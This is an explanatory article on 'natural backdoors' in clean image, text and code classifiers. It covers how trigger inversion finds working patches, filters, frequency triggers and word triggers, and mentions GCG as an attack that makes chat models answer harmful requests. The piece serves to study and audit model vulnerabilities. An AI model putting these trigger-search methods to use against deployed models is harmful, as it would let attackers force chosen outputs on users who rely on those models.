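# Natural Backdoors in Pretrained Models and What Backdoor Scanners Cover

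## What a backdoor is and how a model can have one without an attacker

A backdoor is a weakness in a machine-learning model that is exposed by one fixed change to the input, called a trigger. The model works as its users expect on inputs without the trigger, but gives an output that an attacker wants on most inputs with it. A trigger can be a coloured square on a photograph, a word inserted into a film review, or a rule that shifts the colours of a whole picture. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's output.

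Backdoors matter most to people who use models they did not train. Training a large network is expensive, so many developers download one from a public repository and use it as is or adapt it to their own task, usually without seeing its training data. Backdoor scanners are programs that examine a model and report whether it appears to contain a backdoor. Most of the research behind them assumes that someone put the backdoor there. Since 2022, several groups have argued that this assumption is too narrow because working triggers also occur in clean models, those whose data and training nobody tampered with.

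### A backdoor that somebody planted

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The researchers copied some training images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on them along with the original images.

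The resulting network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of stop signs that had a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it. The network labelled the photo a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The training procedure is standard and fits whatever labels it receives, so the network learns that a stop sign with a yellow square is another kind of speed-limit sign. In their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the image. Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because no test image has a yellow square on it.

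This is an injected backdoor, which someone puts into a model on purpose by poisoning its training data or altering its weights. Gu and colleagues distinguished it from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has adjusted to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. They wrote that adversarial examples are "bugs in non-malicious models, whereas our attack introduces a backdoor". Later work has made this distinction much harder to maintain.

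### The claim that poisoning is unnecessary

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* that an attacker can get the same result from a model that nobody has tampered with. Tao, Cheng and colleagues kept the argument in the 2024 conference version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, but replaced the word "natural" with "inherent".

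Tao and colleagues' simplest case is VGG16, an image classifier from the official website of the PyTorch software library, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They found a patch of roughly 22 by 22 pixels, in images of 224 by 224, that makes the model assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class. An injected patch shown for comparison covers about five times the area. A natural backdoor is a working trigger in a model trained normally on clean data, and their search found 315 of them in about fifty downloaded models. They trust the publishers that these models are clean, which is a mild assumption for well-known ImageNet models.

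To call such a thing a backdoor they needed a definition with no mention of poisoning, and Tao and colleagues build one from four conditions. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that is small when the model's output agrees with a given label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs. The first condition is that the model is accurate:

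$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big] \le \eta$$

where $\eta$ is some small threshold. The next two conditions share a formula. Let $g$ be the trigger, written as a function that takes an input and returns the altered input, and let $y_t$ be the label the attacker wants. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_v)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)),y_t)\big] \le \tau$$

with $\tau$ another small threshold. The average here runs over inputs of one class, the victim class $y_v$. The formula requires that the trigger causes the target output, and also that one trigger does so for most inputs, because the same $g$ has to serve for all of them. A trigger that meets this condition for one class is label-specific. If the average runs over inputs of every class, the trigger is universal.

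Since $g$ is a function, the same trigger can add different pixels to different images. For another clean network, DenseNet-161, Tao and colleagues found a fixed function that computes a different patch and position for each photograph. It made the network classify every cat they tested as a bird.

The fourth condition is that a human would still classify the altered input correctly. With $f^{(h)}$ for the label a person would give,

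$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f^{(h)}(g(x)),f^{(h)}(x))\big] \le \gamma$$

The trigger may be plainly visible, as the Post-it is. It only has to leave the person's answer alone.

Without this last condition, every accurate classifier would have a backdoor, because $g$ could replace any input with a photograph of a bird and the model would answer "bird" every time. A trigger is alarming because it changes the model's answer without changing the right answer.

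Nobody can write down $f^{(h)}$, however, and a search that tries thousands of candidate triggers cannot stop to ask a person about each. So Tao and colleagues replace the human with a limit on distance:

$$\Phi\big(h(g(x)),h(x)\big) \le \beta$$

Here $h$ turns an image into a description of it, $\Phi$ measures how far apart two descriptions are, and $\beta$ is the largest distance allowed. For a patch, $h$ can leave the image as it is and $\Phi$ can count the changed pixels. That count is useless for a trigger that recolours the whole image like a photo filter, so for filters $h$ extracts the image's style (the mean and spread of its pixel values, or of a network's internal activations) and $\Phi$ is straight-line distance. To test how general the definition is, they also described images by their spatial frequencies, which none of the injected attacks in their catalogue had required. Across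 20 models, they found triggers within a small bound that worked on 89.40% of inputs on average. These triggers look like raindrops or ripples on water.

The substitution has a drawback, though. A small patch over the digit that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign changes few pixels but also changes what a driver reads. The composite attack, which the definition is meant to cover, replaces half of the picture with an object from another class, so a person might reasonably hesitate to give the result a single label. Any count of natural backdoors therefore depends on which $h$ and $\beta$ the searchers chose, and a search with a permissive enough $\beta$ will find a backdoor in any model.

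None of the four conditions refers to how the trigger got into the model. Tao and colleagues intend this, and they compare it with software, where a security hole is the same whether someone planted it deliberately or a programmer introduced it by mistake. The four conditions alone therefore cannot distinguish an injected backdoor from a natural one, because the difference lies in the model's history.

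### What each attacker needs

To inject a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the model's training. In Gu and colleagues' paper, the attacker either trains the model for a customer or uploads a finished one to a repository, and may add training examples, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. This access lets the attacker choose the trigger. Gu and colleagues point out that the trigger can therefore be something nobody would notice, which is an advantage over the stickers other researchers had designed to fool honestly trained networks.

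An attacker who exploits a natural backdoor has to use whatever trigger a search finds, but needs far less to start with. Tao and colleagues assume the attacker has only the finished model and a small number of inputs. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that process program source code, adds the case of an attacker who cannot obtain the model. This attacker queries the model, trains a substitute to reproduce its answers (knowledge distillation), searches the substitute for triggers, and tries them on the original. Chen and colleagues also note that a natural trigger may need no attacker, since an ordinary user's input can happen to contain it.

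People who download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can protect themselves well against an injected backdoor by choosing a trustworthy publisher and verifying the file. These precautions don't protect against a natural backdoor, because an attacker can download the same file and take as long as they need to find one.

That search usually takes the form of trigger inversion, which starts from a chosen output and looks for a trigger that produces it. The searcher picks a target label, applies an arbitrary pattern to a handful of clean inputs, and measures how far the model is from answering with the target label on all of them. The searcher then adjusts the pattern slightly to bring the model closer, and repeats, often with a penalty that keeps the pattern small. After enough rounds, the searcher has either found a working trigger or failed, and moves on to the next label.

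Defenders invented this procedure to catch injected backdoors. In a poisoned model, the attacker's chosen label should be much easier to reach than the others, so a label with an unusually easy trigger is suspicious. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year detection programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, describes it as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, though it takes a lot of computing time. On a clean model, the procedure still returns the best pattern it can find for each label, and some of those patterns work very well. An attacker looking for such patterns can run the same search as a defender.

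### Whether these are backdoors or adversarial examples

Researchers have known for years that a single pattern can fool a model on many inputs even when nobody has tampered with the model, and they have treated this as a case of adversarial examples. An obvious objection, then, is that "natural backdoor" is just a more alarming name for an old finding.

The usual comparison is with universal adversarial perturbations. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern $v$, with its size kept under a limit, that changes a classifier's label for most images $x$ when added to them. They found such patterns for all six ImageNet networks they tested. The patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on validation images while changing no pixel by more than 10, in images whose brightest pixels average about 250.

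Tao and colleagues reply that, unlike universal perturbations, their triggers have a target label and can be patches, warps or filters. They say a universal perturbation alters only the input itself and stays imperceptible because the largest pixel change is capped.

This slightly oversimplifies the 2016 paper. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran their experiments with a limit on straight-line distance. They set no target label, but when they drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images moved to, the arrows converged on a small number of "dominant labels". Tao and colleagues' catalogue also includes triggers under a cap on the largest pixel change, and a universal perturbation with a target label would fit there unchanged.

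The adversarial patch is a harder case for them. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes using optimisation to produce a sticker that makes a classifier output a chosen class in any scene. The demonstration also uses VGG16, which labels a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed sticker is placed beside the banana.

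The sticker meets all four conditions because it has a target, is plainly visible, works across images, and leaves the banana recognizable to a person. Brown and colleagues also made it work at random positions, sizes and angles, which is harder than keeping the patch in the same place in every image, as Tao and colleagues do in their simplest case. So the target and type of change do not separate natural backdoors from adversarial examples in general. The remaining difference is breadth, since Tao and colleagues' framework covers filters, warps and input-dependent patches under one definition, which neither of the older papers attempted. That breadth is useful, but it does not make natural backdoors a new kind of thing.

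Chen and colleagues instead distinguish universal perturbations from natural triggers by their origin. They describe a universal perturbation as an artificial pattern that someone crafts to exploit a model's sensitivity, and it need not correspond to anything meaningful. A natural trigger, by contrast, is a feature that occurs in the training data, such as a variable name that happens to correlate with one label, and that the model has learned as a shortcut. Biased training data is a plausible cause of many natural backdoors. But sorting triggers by origin quickly runs into problems.

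Chen and colleagues find their triggers by trigger inversion, minimising a loss just as the designers of adversarial patterns do. They acknowledge this and describe the triggers as probes that reveal features the model had already learned. That position is coherent, but it means the method of discovery cannot distinguish natural triggers from adversarial patterns. The distinction then depends on showing, for each trigger, that it reflects the training data.

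An older result labelled "adversarial" passes Chen and colleagues' test for a natural backdoor. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched normally trained text models for short word sequences that force a chosen answer. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues connect their triggers for this task to known biases in the dataset, which is what Chen and colleagues require of a natural backdoor, but present them as a new form of universal adversarial perturbation.

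The same search also produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a sentiment model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The phrase matches no obvious feature of film reviews, and the search had excluded words that carry sentiment. The same optimisation procedure, run on normally trained models, therefore finds some triggers that trace back to the training data and others that look like noise. Someone who has the weights but not the training data is unlikely to be able to tell them apart.

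Natural backdoors and targeted universal adversarial examples probably overlap too heavily for either reply to separate them. Reese and colleagues object for a different reason. In their detailed analysis they prefer "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan", their programme's word for a backdoor, implies that somebody intended it. That is a fair objection, but keeping the word "backdoor" is practical because a scanner that relies on trigger inversion will react to a strong trigger whatever its origin, and an attacker can use the trigger either way.

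### Other things called natural backdoors

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) also uses the phrase more loosely, for the underlying conditions that make a model misjudge its input, such as whatever it is about a stretch of road that leads a self-driving car into error. But its examples are closer to the usual meaning. Trigger inversion on clean models for handwritten digits, German traffic signs and celebrity faces produced triggers with success rates of 81.42%, 73.66% and 90.48%.

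A more serious confusion is that "natural backdoor" is also used for everyday objects that serve as triggers in planted backdoors. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers photographed volunteers with each of seven off-the-shelf objects to poison face-recognition models. Collecting such pictures is slow, so in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for existing image collections in which a suitable object already appears next to many others. If enough photographs of tables include a pencil, someone can relabel those photographs "chair" and train a model on them, which makes the pencil a trigger. They call the pencil a natural backdoor. Although the photographs are natural, the backdoor is injected by the definition above, because somebody changed the labels on purpose.

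More recent attacks leave every training image unchanged and alter only labels. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, use a generative model to find image features that already occur in the data and would serve as triggers. Their attack lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, search for patterns that are common in the data and relabel the images that contain them. Because the patterns also occur in clean data, the backdoor survives when a defender distils the model into a new one using only clean images, and attack success stays above 96%. Both attacks inject backdoors whose triggers are ordinary image content, so a trigger that looks as if it came from the data is not evidence that the backdoor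 arose without an attacker.

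## How to search an image classifier for natural triggers

Trigger inversion uses the same mathematics as training a classifier, but it adjusts the trigger and keeps the weights fixed. Tao and colleagues built a version that handles many forms of trigger and ran it on 40 clean image classifiers. To run it on a downloaded model, a user needs the weights, some ordinary images and computing time.

### Choosing a target and a limit on the change

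The searcher first chooses the label that the trigger should produce and, for a label-specific trigger, the victim class. The CIFAR-10 image dataset has ten classes, which gives ten possible targets for a universal trigger and 90 ordered pairs of victim and target. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and so 999,000 pairs. Few users could search them all, so a search that finds nothing has usually covered only a small sample of the possibilities.

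The searcher also has to choose how to measure the size of a change, because limiting the size is a proxy for requiring that a person would still classify the image correctly. Tao and colleagues took their measures from published backdoor injection attacks. They collected 20 attacks, 11 of them for images, and sorted those 11 into four classes by the quantity each attack keeps small.

Some attacks change few pixels but can change them completely. The simplest example is the Post-it on the stop sign. Others include "dynamic" and "input-aware" triggers, whose pattern and position vary from image to image, and the composite attack, which pastes half of one picture over half of another.

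Other attacks alter nearly every pixel but keep the total change small. WaNet, for example, warps the picture so slightly that it looks almost unchanged. The "invisible" attack uses a neural network to hide a short string of text in the picture as faint noise.

Attacks that mix a second picture into the input image limit how much any single pixel can change. The blend attack mixes in a cartoon or a random pattern at a weight of at most 20%. Variants imitate a reflection in glass or add faint stripes (the SIG attack).

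A photo filter exceeds all of these limits because it changes every pixel, sometimes by a lot. Instagram's Gotham filter turns a photograph grey, and an attack called DFST gives every picture the colours of a sunrise, but people can still recognise what is in the photograph. For such triggers, Tao and colleagues measure the change in features, the numbers a separate network computes to describe things like colour and texture.

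### Writing the trigger so that a computer can adjust it

A patch has a simple formula:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one. The pattern $\delta$ holds the trigger's colours as a grid of pixel values. The mask $m$ is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids entry by entry. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel. A mask of 0.2 everywhere gives a blend of 80% original image and 20% pattern.

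To cover triggers that vary with the image, Tao and colleagues turn the mask and the pattern into functions of $x$:

$$g_\theta(x) = (1-m_{\theta_1}(x))\odot x + m_{\theta_1}(x)\odot\delta_{\theta_2}(x)$$

The search adjusts the parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. For an ordinary patch, these are the entries of the mask and the pattern, which are the same for every image. For a dynamic trigger, they are the weights of two neural networks, one that sets the position and one that generates the pattern. For a composite trigger, the mask is fixed at 1 over half the image and 0 over the rest, so the search only has to find the pattern.

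Warps and filters need another form, because they transform the whole picture:

$$g_\theta(x) = \text{Decoder}(\text{conv}_\theta(\text{Encoder}(x)))$$

The encoder is an existing network that turns an image into features, and the decoder turns features back into an image. One convolutional layer between them recombines neighbouring features in the same way at every position, and its weights are the trigger. Tao and colleagues found that a single layer was enough for the attacks in their catalogue. The encoder and decoder can be trained on a common dataset such as ImageNet even if the model under examination was trained on other data, so the user does not need to build new ones for each downloaded model. For simple filters, the layer can act directly on the pixels.

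### Minimising the loss

The search then looks for the values of $\theta$ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_v)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(g_\theta(x)),y_t\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{reg}=k\left[\frac{\Phi\big(h(g_\theta(x)),h(x)\big)}{\beta}\right]^b$$

The first term is the classification loss from the definition of a backdoor. It is small when the model $f$ gives the target label $y_t$ to images that carry the trigger. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over images of the victim class $y_v$, or of every class for a universal trigger. The second term penalizes the trigger's size. As before, $h$ maps an image to its description, $\Phi$ measures the distance between two descriptions and $\beta$ is the largest distance allowed. The constants $\lambda$ and $k$ set the weight of the size penalty relative to the classification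 loss, and the exponent $b$ is greater than 1.

The exponent $b$ determines how sharply the penalty rises near the limit. At exactly the permitted size, the fraction equals 1, so the penalty is $k$. If $b$ were 10, a trigger half the permitted size would have about a thousandth of that penalty, and one twice the permitted size would have about a thousand times as much. Size therefore has little effect on the search while the trigger is small, and the search mainly improves how well the trigger works.

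The search lowers this quantity round by round, like any trigger inversion. The procedure doesn't prevent the final trigger from exceeding the limit, so Tao and colleagues check it against their definition afterwards.

Each class of trigger uses its own distance in the penalty:

| What stays small | Form of the trigger | Distance in the penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | Mask and pattern | $\lVert m_{\theta_1}(x)\rVert_0$, the number of mask entries that are not 0 | Patch |
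| Total pixel change | Encoder, layer, decoder | $\lVert g_\theta(x)-x\rVert_2$, the square root of the summed squared changes | WaNet |
| Largest pixel change | Mask and pattern | $\lVert m_{\theta_1}(x)\rVert_\infty$, the largest mask entry | Blend |
| Feature change | Encoder, layer, decoder | $\lVert h(g_\theta(x))-h(x)\rVert_2$, the same distance between features | Filter |

The first of these distances, a count of pixels, changes in whole steps, so it gives the search no gradient to follow. Programs that look for patches therefore minimise a smoother quantity. Neural Cleanse, a scanner for injected backdoors, minimises the sum of the mask's values.

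A searcher can also impose a strict limit instead of a penalty. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does this for adapted versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts that name the classes. For each class $c$ it looks for a single pattern $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta\ -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

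where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of images and $l_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. The bracket is the target's lead over its strongest rival, so the search has to beat only one competitor at a time, however many classes there are. The images need no labels and can be unrelated to the model's task. This is convenient for someone who has downloaded the weights and nothing else.

A search can find only triggers that fit its chosen form and limit. The strict limit allows each pixel to move by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, while a 20% blend can move it by as much as 51. A search under the strict limit cannot return a yellow Post-it on a red sign, because the paper changes the pixels by far more than 4 steps, but it may still find a faint pattern that leads to the same label.

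### The patch on VGG16

Tao and colleagues found a patch for VGG16 that measures about 22 by 22 pixels and covers 0.9% of the picture. With the patch added, the model gave the target label to 93.82% of the ImageNet validation set, or about 46,900 of its 50,000 pictures, although only 50 belong to each class.

Testing a trigger on many images matters as much as finding it, because a search with enough adjustable pixels can produce a pattern that works on the images used in the search and on few others. Tao and colleagues used 300 images to construct a patch for VGG16, an ImageNet model, so the patch's success on 50,000 images means that it exploits something general in how the model recognises its target class.

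The injected patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison comes from a poisoned ImageNet model in an earlier paper on scanning. It measures about 48 by 48 pixels, or 4.6% of the picture. They conclude that the natural backdoor is easier to exploit than the injected one, but the sizes alone don't support that, because their search favored smaller patches, whereas the poisoner could pick any size that worked. A fair comparison would use the smallest patch that a poisoner can make work. The example does establish that a limit on patch size loose enough to allow ordinary injected triggers will also allow natural ones.

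### What the search found in 40 models

Tao and colleagues randomly selected 20 of the 36 ImageNet classifiers on the PyTorch website and 20 of the 32 CIFAR-10 classifiers in two popular GitHub repositories, and they published the seed. The 40 models cover 34 architectures from 15 families. On each model, they tried five or six random target labels for universal triggers and three to five random pairs of classes for label-specific ones.

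Most searches used 300 images for an ImageNet model and 100 for a CIFAR-10 model. Searches for dynamic triggers used 2,000 images, and searches for input-aware triggers used 5,000, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set. Needing 5,000 images is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the attacker has the finished model and "a small number of input samples". Such an attacker could find patch and filter triggers, but may not have enough images to find triggers that adapt to each image.

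Before searching clean models, Tao and colleagues tested the search on models with known injected backdoors to see whether it recovered the planted triggers. For most attacks, the recovered trigger looked much like the original. For the composite and invisible attacks it often did not, but they counted it as a success because it still worked, sometimes on 100% of images. That part of the check is weak because composite triggers also worked on practically every clean model, so finding one in a poisoned model is little evidence that the search has found the planted one.

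The table gives success rates on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. For universal triggers, Tao and colleagues report the highest rate found on each model, so the averages are for the best target label tried on each model, not a typical one.

| Trigger | What stays small | Universal, average | Universal, lowest and highest model | Label-specific, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Number of pixels | 88.31% | 75.89% to 95.54% | 94.52% |
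| Dynamic | Number of pixels | 83.58% | 59.10% to 97.96% | 89.22% |
| Input-aware | Number of pixels | 57.73% | 37.46% to 82.08% | 46.99% |
| Composite | Number of pixels | 99.95% | 99.86% to 100% | 99.96% |
| WaNet | Total pixel change | 31.50% | 18.90% to 46.38% | 44.50% |
| Invisible | Total pixel change | 95.53% | 73.45% to 99.60% | 91.22% |
| Blend | Largest pixel change | 86.39% | 61.34% to 99.91% | 94.67% |
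| Reflection | Largest pixel change | 79.72% | 60.47% to 91.89% | 83.92% |
| SIG | Largest pixel change | 68.65% | 39.32% to 86.31% | 73.45% |
| Filter | Feature change | 67.99% | 29.51% to 94.41% | 68.31% |
| DFST | Feature change | 89.78% | 74.12% to 98.08% | 96.64% |

A universal trigger's success rate is measured on the whole test set, including images already in the target class. With ten classes, a trigger that did nothing would therefore score about 10%. The patch results are far above this on every model. They are the strongest evidence in the study, since a small patch is also the change least likely to confuse a person.

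To find out how exposed a downloaded model is, you have to search that model, because averages across models are a poor guide. Blend triggers reached between 61% and 70% on six of the models and about 90% or more on the other 14, so hardly any model is close to the mean. For filter triggers, the highest and lowest rates, 94.41% and 29.51%, both came from VGG11 models.

WaNet is the one kind of trigger that Tao and colleagues say does not occur naturally. They reason that such precise twists of fine lines do not happen in the real world, so a model cannot learn them there. That may be right, but the label-specific results make it look less clear-cut. In those results, WaNet triggers averaged 44.50%, just below the 46.99% for input-aware triggers, which Tao and colleagues do count as natural backdoors. WaNet also scored higher than input-aware triggers on eight of the 20 models. The invisible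 attack uses the same form of trigger and the same kind of penalty as WaNet, but it scored above 90%. The gap between WaNet and the invisible attack probably reflects their particular limits and settings as well as what the models have learned.

Results on the ImageNet models were broadly similar. Almost all universal patches worked on more than 80% of images, and filter triggers made two of the models classify up to 98% of victim-class images as the target class. But the search found no working universal trigger based on feature change for several of the models.

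### A trigger in the frequencies of an image

The searches so far all imitate attacks that somebody had already published. The search for the frequency triggers mentioned earlier does not. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) computes how much of each wave it contains:

$$h(u,v)=\sum_{p=0}^{M-1}\sum_{q=0}^{N-1}x(p,q)\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\left(\frac{pu}{M}+\frac{qv}{N}\right)}$$

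The picture has $M$ rows and $N$ columns, $x(p,q)$ is the value of the pixel in row $p$ and column $q$, and $\mathrm{i}$ is the square root of $-1$. Each pair $(u,v)$ stands for one wave. Fine waves, the high frequencies, carry sharp edges and texture.

The trigger is again a mask and a pattern, but it acts on the waves:

$$g(x)=\text{DFT}^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\text{DFT}(x)+m\odot\delta\big)$$

The inverse transform $\text{DFT}^{-1}$ turns the altered mixture back into a picture. To keep the change small, the search limits the sum of the absolute changes in frequency, with $\beta=0.05$. Running this search on the 20 CIFAR-10 models produced the triggers behind the 89.40% average. They mostly alter the high frequencies, so they look like raindrops or ripples. In further tests, success rates mostly exceeded 80% on ImageNet models and 90% on CIFAR-10 models, but the search found no working trigger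 for two of the five pairs of classes.

This result weakens any claim to have searched a model completely. Tao and colleagues found another family of working triggers using only a new description of the image and a few lines of mathematics, and they expect there are more families to find. A user who runs all of Tao and colleagues' searches and finds nothing has ruled out only some of the triggers in five families, and only for the labels tested.

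### Whether a person would still give the right answer

Tao and colleagues accept a natural trigger if it is no larger than its injected counterpart. This rule makes the two kinds comparable and prevents searchers from picking whatever limit gives the most hits. But the limits then come from attackers, who chose them for their own purposes and did not have to keep the picture recognisable. The frequency trigger had no injected counterpart, so Tao and colleagues had to set its limit themselves.

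The rule can fail badly for composite triggers. The injected composite attack replaces 50% of the picture, so a natural composite trigger may do the same. This is less of a problem in the injected attack because the attacker trains the model to output a third class. For example, the poisoned model classifies a picture that is half car and half airplane as "cat", which no person would.

A clean model has had no such training. The search fills half the image with whatever pattern best produces the target label, and for the label "airplane", a drawing of an airplane works well. The composite trigger that Tao and colleagues illustrate does look partly like an airplane. They also call the 99.95% success rate unsurprising, because half an image from another class will very likely flip the result. If so, the model's output reflects what is in the image. A person might well label the image "airplane"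 too, in which case the trigger has changed the correct label as well as the model's output, which violates their fourth condition.

Some composite triggers may still be genuine, for instance if the pasted half does not resemble anything a person could name. The published success rates do not separate these from the rest. Until somebody separates them, it is safer to leave composite triggers out of any estimate of how common natural backdoors are.

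The rule works much better for the other types. A limit of 4.6% on an ImageNet picture allows a 48-by-48-pixel patch, which is larger than an entire CIFAR-10 picture and can hold a recognisable thumbnail of the target class. A person asked to classify the photograph would still almost certainly name its main subject. A 20% blend leaves the original picture dominant, and people recognise filtered photographs every day.

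Neither version of the study reports a test with human viewers, but one would not be hard to arrange, since only the triggers that succeeded in the search need testing. Someone who does not know the target could label 20 altered pictures for each trigger in a few minutes. A user who searches one downloaded model can and should test every trigger found this way before calling any of them a backdoor.

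### How many natural backdoors there were

Tao and colleagues report a total of 315 natural backdoors in both versions of their paper, but the 2022 preprint covers 56 models and the 2024 conference version covers 54. The preprint's 56 are 40 image classifiers, 14 text models and two models that analyse compiled programs. One of these two judges whether two pieces of binary code are similar, and the other predicts the names of functions. The conference version leaves both out, which makes the unchanged total puzzling.

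The total of 315 natural backdoors most likely never included the two binary-code models. According to the preprint, all 56 models have at least one natural backdoor, and these two have five-instruction triggers that succeed more than 80% of the time. Dropping them should therefore have lowered the total by at least two, but both versions give 315. The total may well leave out the text models too, because both versions give it in a comparison with scanners built for image models (which found at most 65) and describe it as covering all four classes of image trigger. If so, the search found about eight natural backdoors per image classifier. Neither version breaks the total down by model or type, so this is an inference.

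Neither version states how often a trigger had to work to count. Both describe the existing scanners' results only as "high ASR" (attack success rate) and give no figure for their own. The threshold makes a large difference to the count. In the table of universal triggers on CIFAR-10 models, which has 220 entries (11 trigger types on each of 20 models), 185 reach a success rate of 50%, but only 118 reach 80%.

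The total also depends on how many target labels the search covered. Five or six labels are at least half of those available on a CIFAR-10 model but a tiny fraction of the thousand on an ImageNet model, and searching more labels would presumably have found more triggers. The 315 therefore counts successes in one sampled search, and it would be a mistake to use it as the number of natural backdoors that 40 or 54 models contain.

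Even without the total, the results support the more modest claim that working triggers are common in clean image classifiers. Of the 118 universal CIFAR-10 entries at 80% or above, 98 are not composite triggers. Seventeen of the 20 models have a universal patch that reaches 80%, and the other three have one that reaches 75%.

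## How to search text and code models for natural triggers

A search on images can improve a trigger in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly redder, but a text trigger can only change by swapping whole tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models split text into. Trying every combination is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{23}$ different five-token triggers.

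### Searching among words

A language model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. Those calculations are differentiable, so a searcher can compute how a small change to the vector would affect the loss. But the changed vector almost never matches a real token, so nobody can type it into a text such as a film review.

Tao and colleagues used two existing trigger inversion programs for text, PICCOLO and DBS, which get round this by blending words while the search is running. Each position $i$ in the trigger holds a mixture of the whole vocabulary $V$:

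$$v_i=\sum_{w\in V}m_{i,w}\,E_w$$

Here $E_w$ is the vector of word $w$, and the weights $m_{i,w}$ lie between 0 and 1. The search adjusts the weights in small steps, as it would adjust the mask of an image patch. At the end, each mixture has to become a single word, with one weight at 1 and the rest at 0. A mixture of two words may work well when neither word works alone, so both programs push the weights toward 0 or 1 during the search.

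Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) uses real tokens throughout. Zou and colleagues published it as an attack that searches for a string to make a chat model answer a harmful request. An auditor can give it a different goal, such as making a classifier output a chosen label.

As in any trigger inversion, the auditor starts with an arbitrary trigger, in this case a string of tokens. The gradient of the loss then gives an estimate of what would happen if token $w$ replaced the current token $t_i$:

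$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx(E_w-E_{t_i})^{\top}\,\nabla_{v_i}\mathcal{L}$$

One gradient calculation estimates how every possible swap at every position would change the loss. The estimates are rough because the formula is accurate only for small movements, and a swap is a large one. So the auditor uses them only to make a shortlist, runs the model on a sample of it, and starts the next round with the swap that had the lowest measured loss.

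The method greedily takes the best single swap it has found at each step, so it can get stuck on a trigger that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would help. Where it gets stuck depends partly on the starting string, so one run is weak evidence about what other triggers the model contains.

### Fourteen text classifiers

Tao and colleagues downloaded 14 clean text classifiers from a popular public collection. Ten judge whether a film review is positive or negative; five of those were trained on IMDB reviews and five on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The other four sort news stories from the AG News dataset into four classes. Tao and colleagues used 40 to 80 texts for each search, then tested the resulting triggers on the whole test set.

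They report that every model has a trigger of at most ten words with an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. In the preprint's appendix, PICCOLO, which varies the trigger length, exceeded 80% in most cases. DBS, which always uses ten words, exceeded 80% on the film review models and 92% on the news models. The claim about every model therefore depends on the ten-word triggers from DBS.

Ten words is a lot to add to a short text. Tao and colleagues print a Rotten Tomatoes sentence of 29 words, and a ten-word trigger would make up about a quarter of the combined text. Some triggers are much shorter. A single word reached 84.78% on an IMDB model, four words passed 94% on three of the Rotten Tomatoes models, and two to six words passed 90% on the news models.

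Tao and colleagues report that the word "tomatoes" flips 90% of "all the test samples" in both film datasets, 25,000 reviews from IMDB and 1,066 from Rotten Tomatoes. That rate can't hold across all the samples, because the table that introduces the trigger lists its goal as turning positive reviews negative, and half of the IMDB test reviews are already negative.

The ASR probably includes inputs that already had the target label, as in the image tests. In that case, the model classified about 22,500 of the 25,000 IMDB reviews as negative. If all 12,500 negative reviews stayed negative, the word flipped about 10,000 of the 12,500 positive ones, or 80%. If the ASR covers only positive reviews, the word flipped 90% of them, so it's a strong trigger either way.

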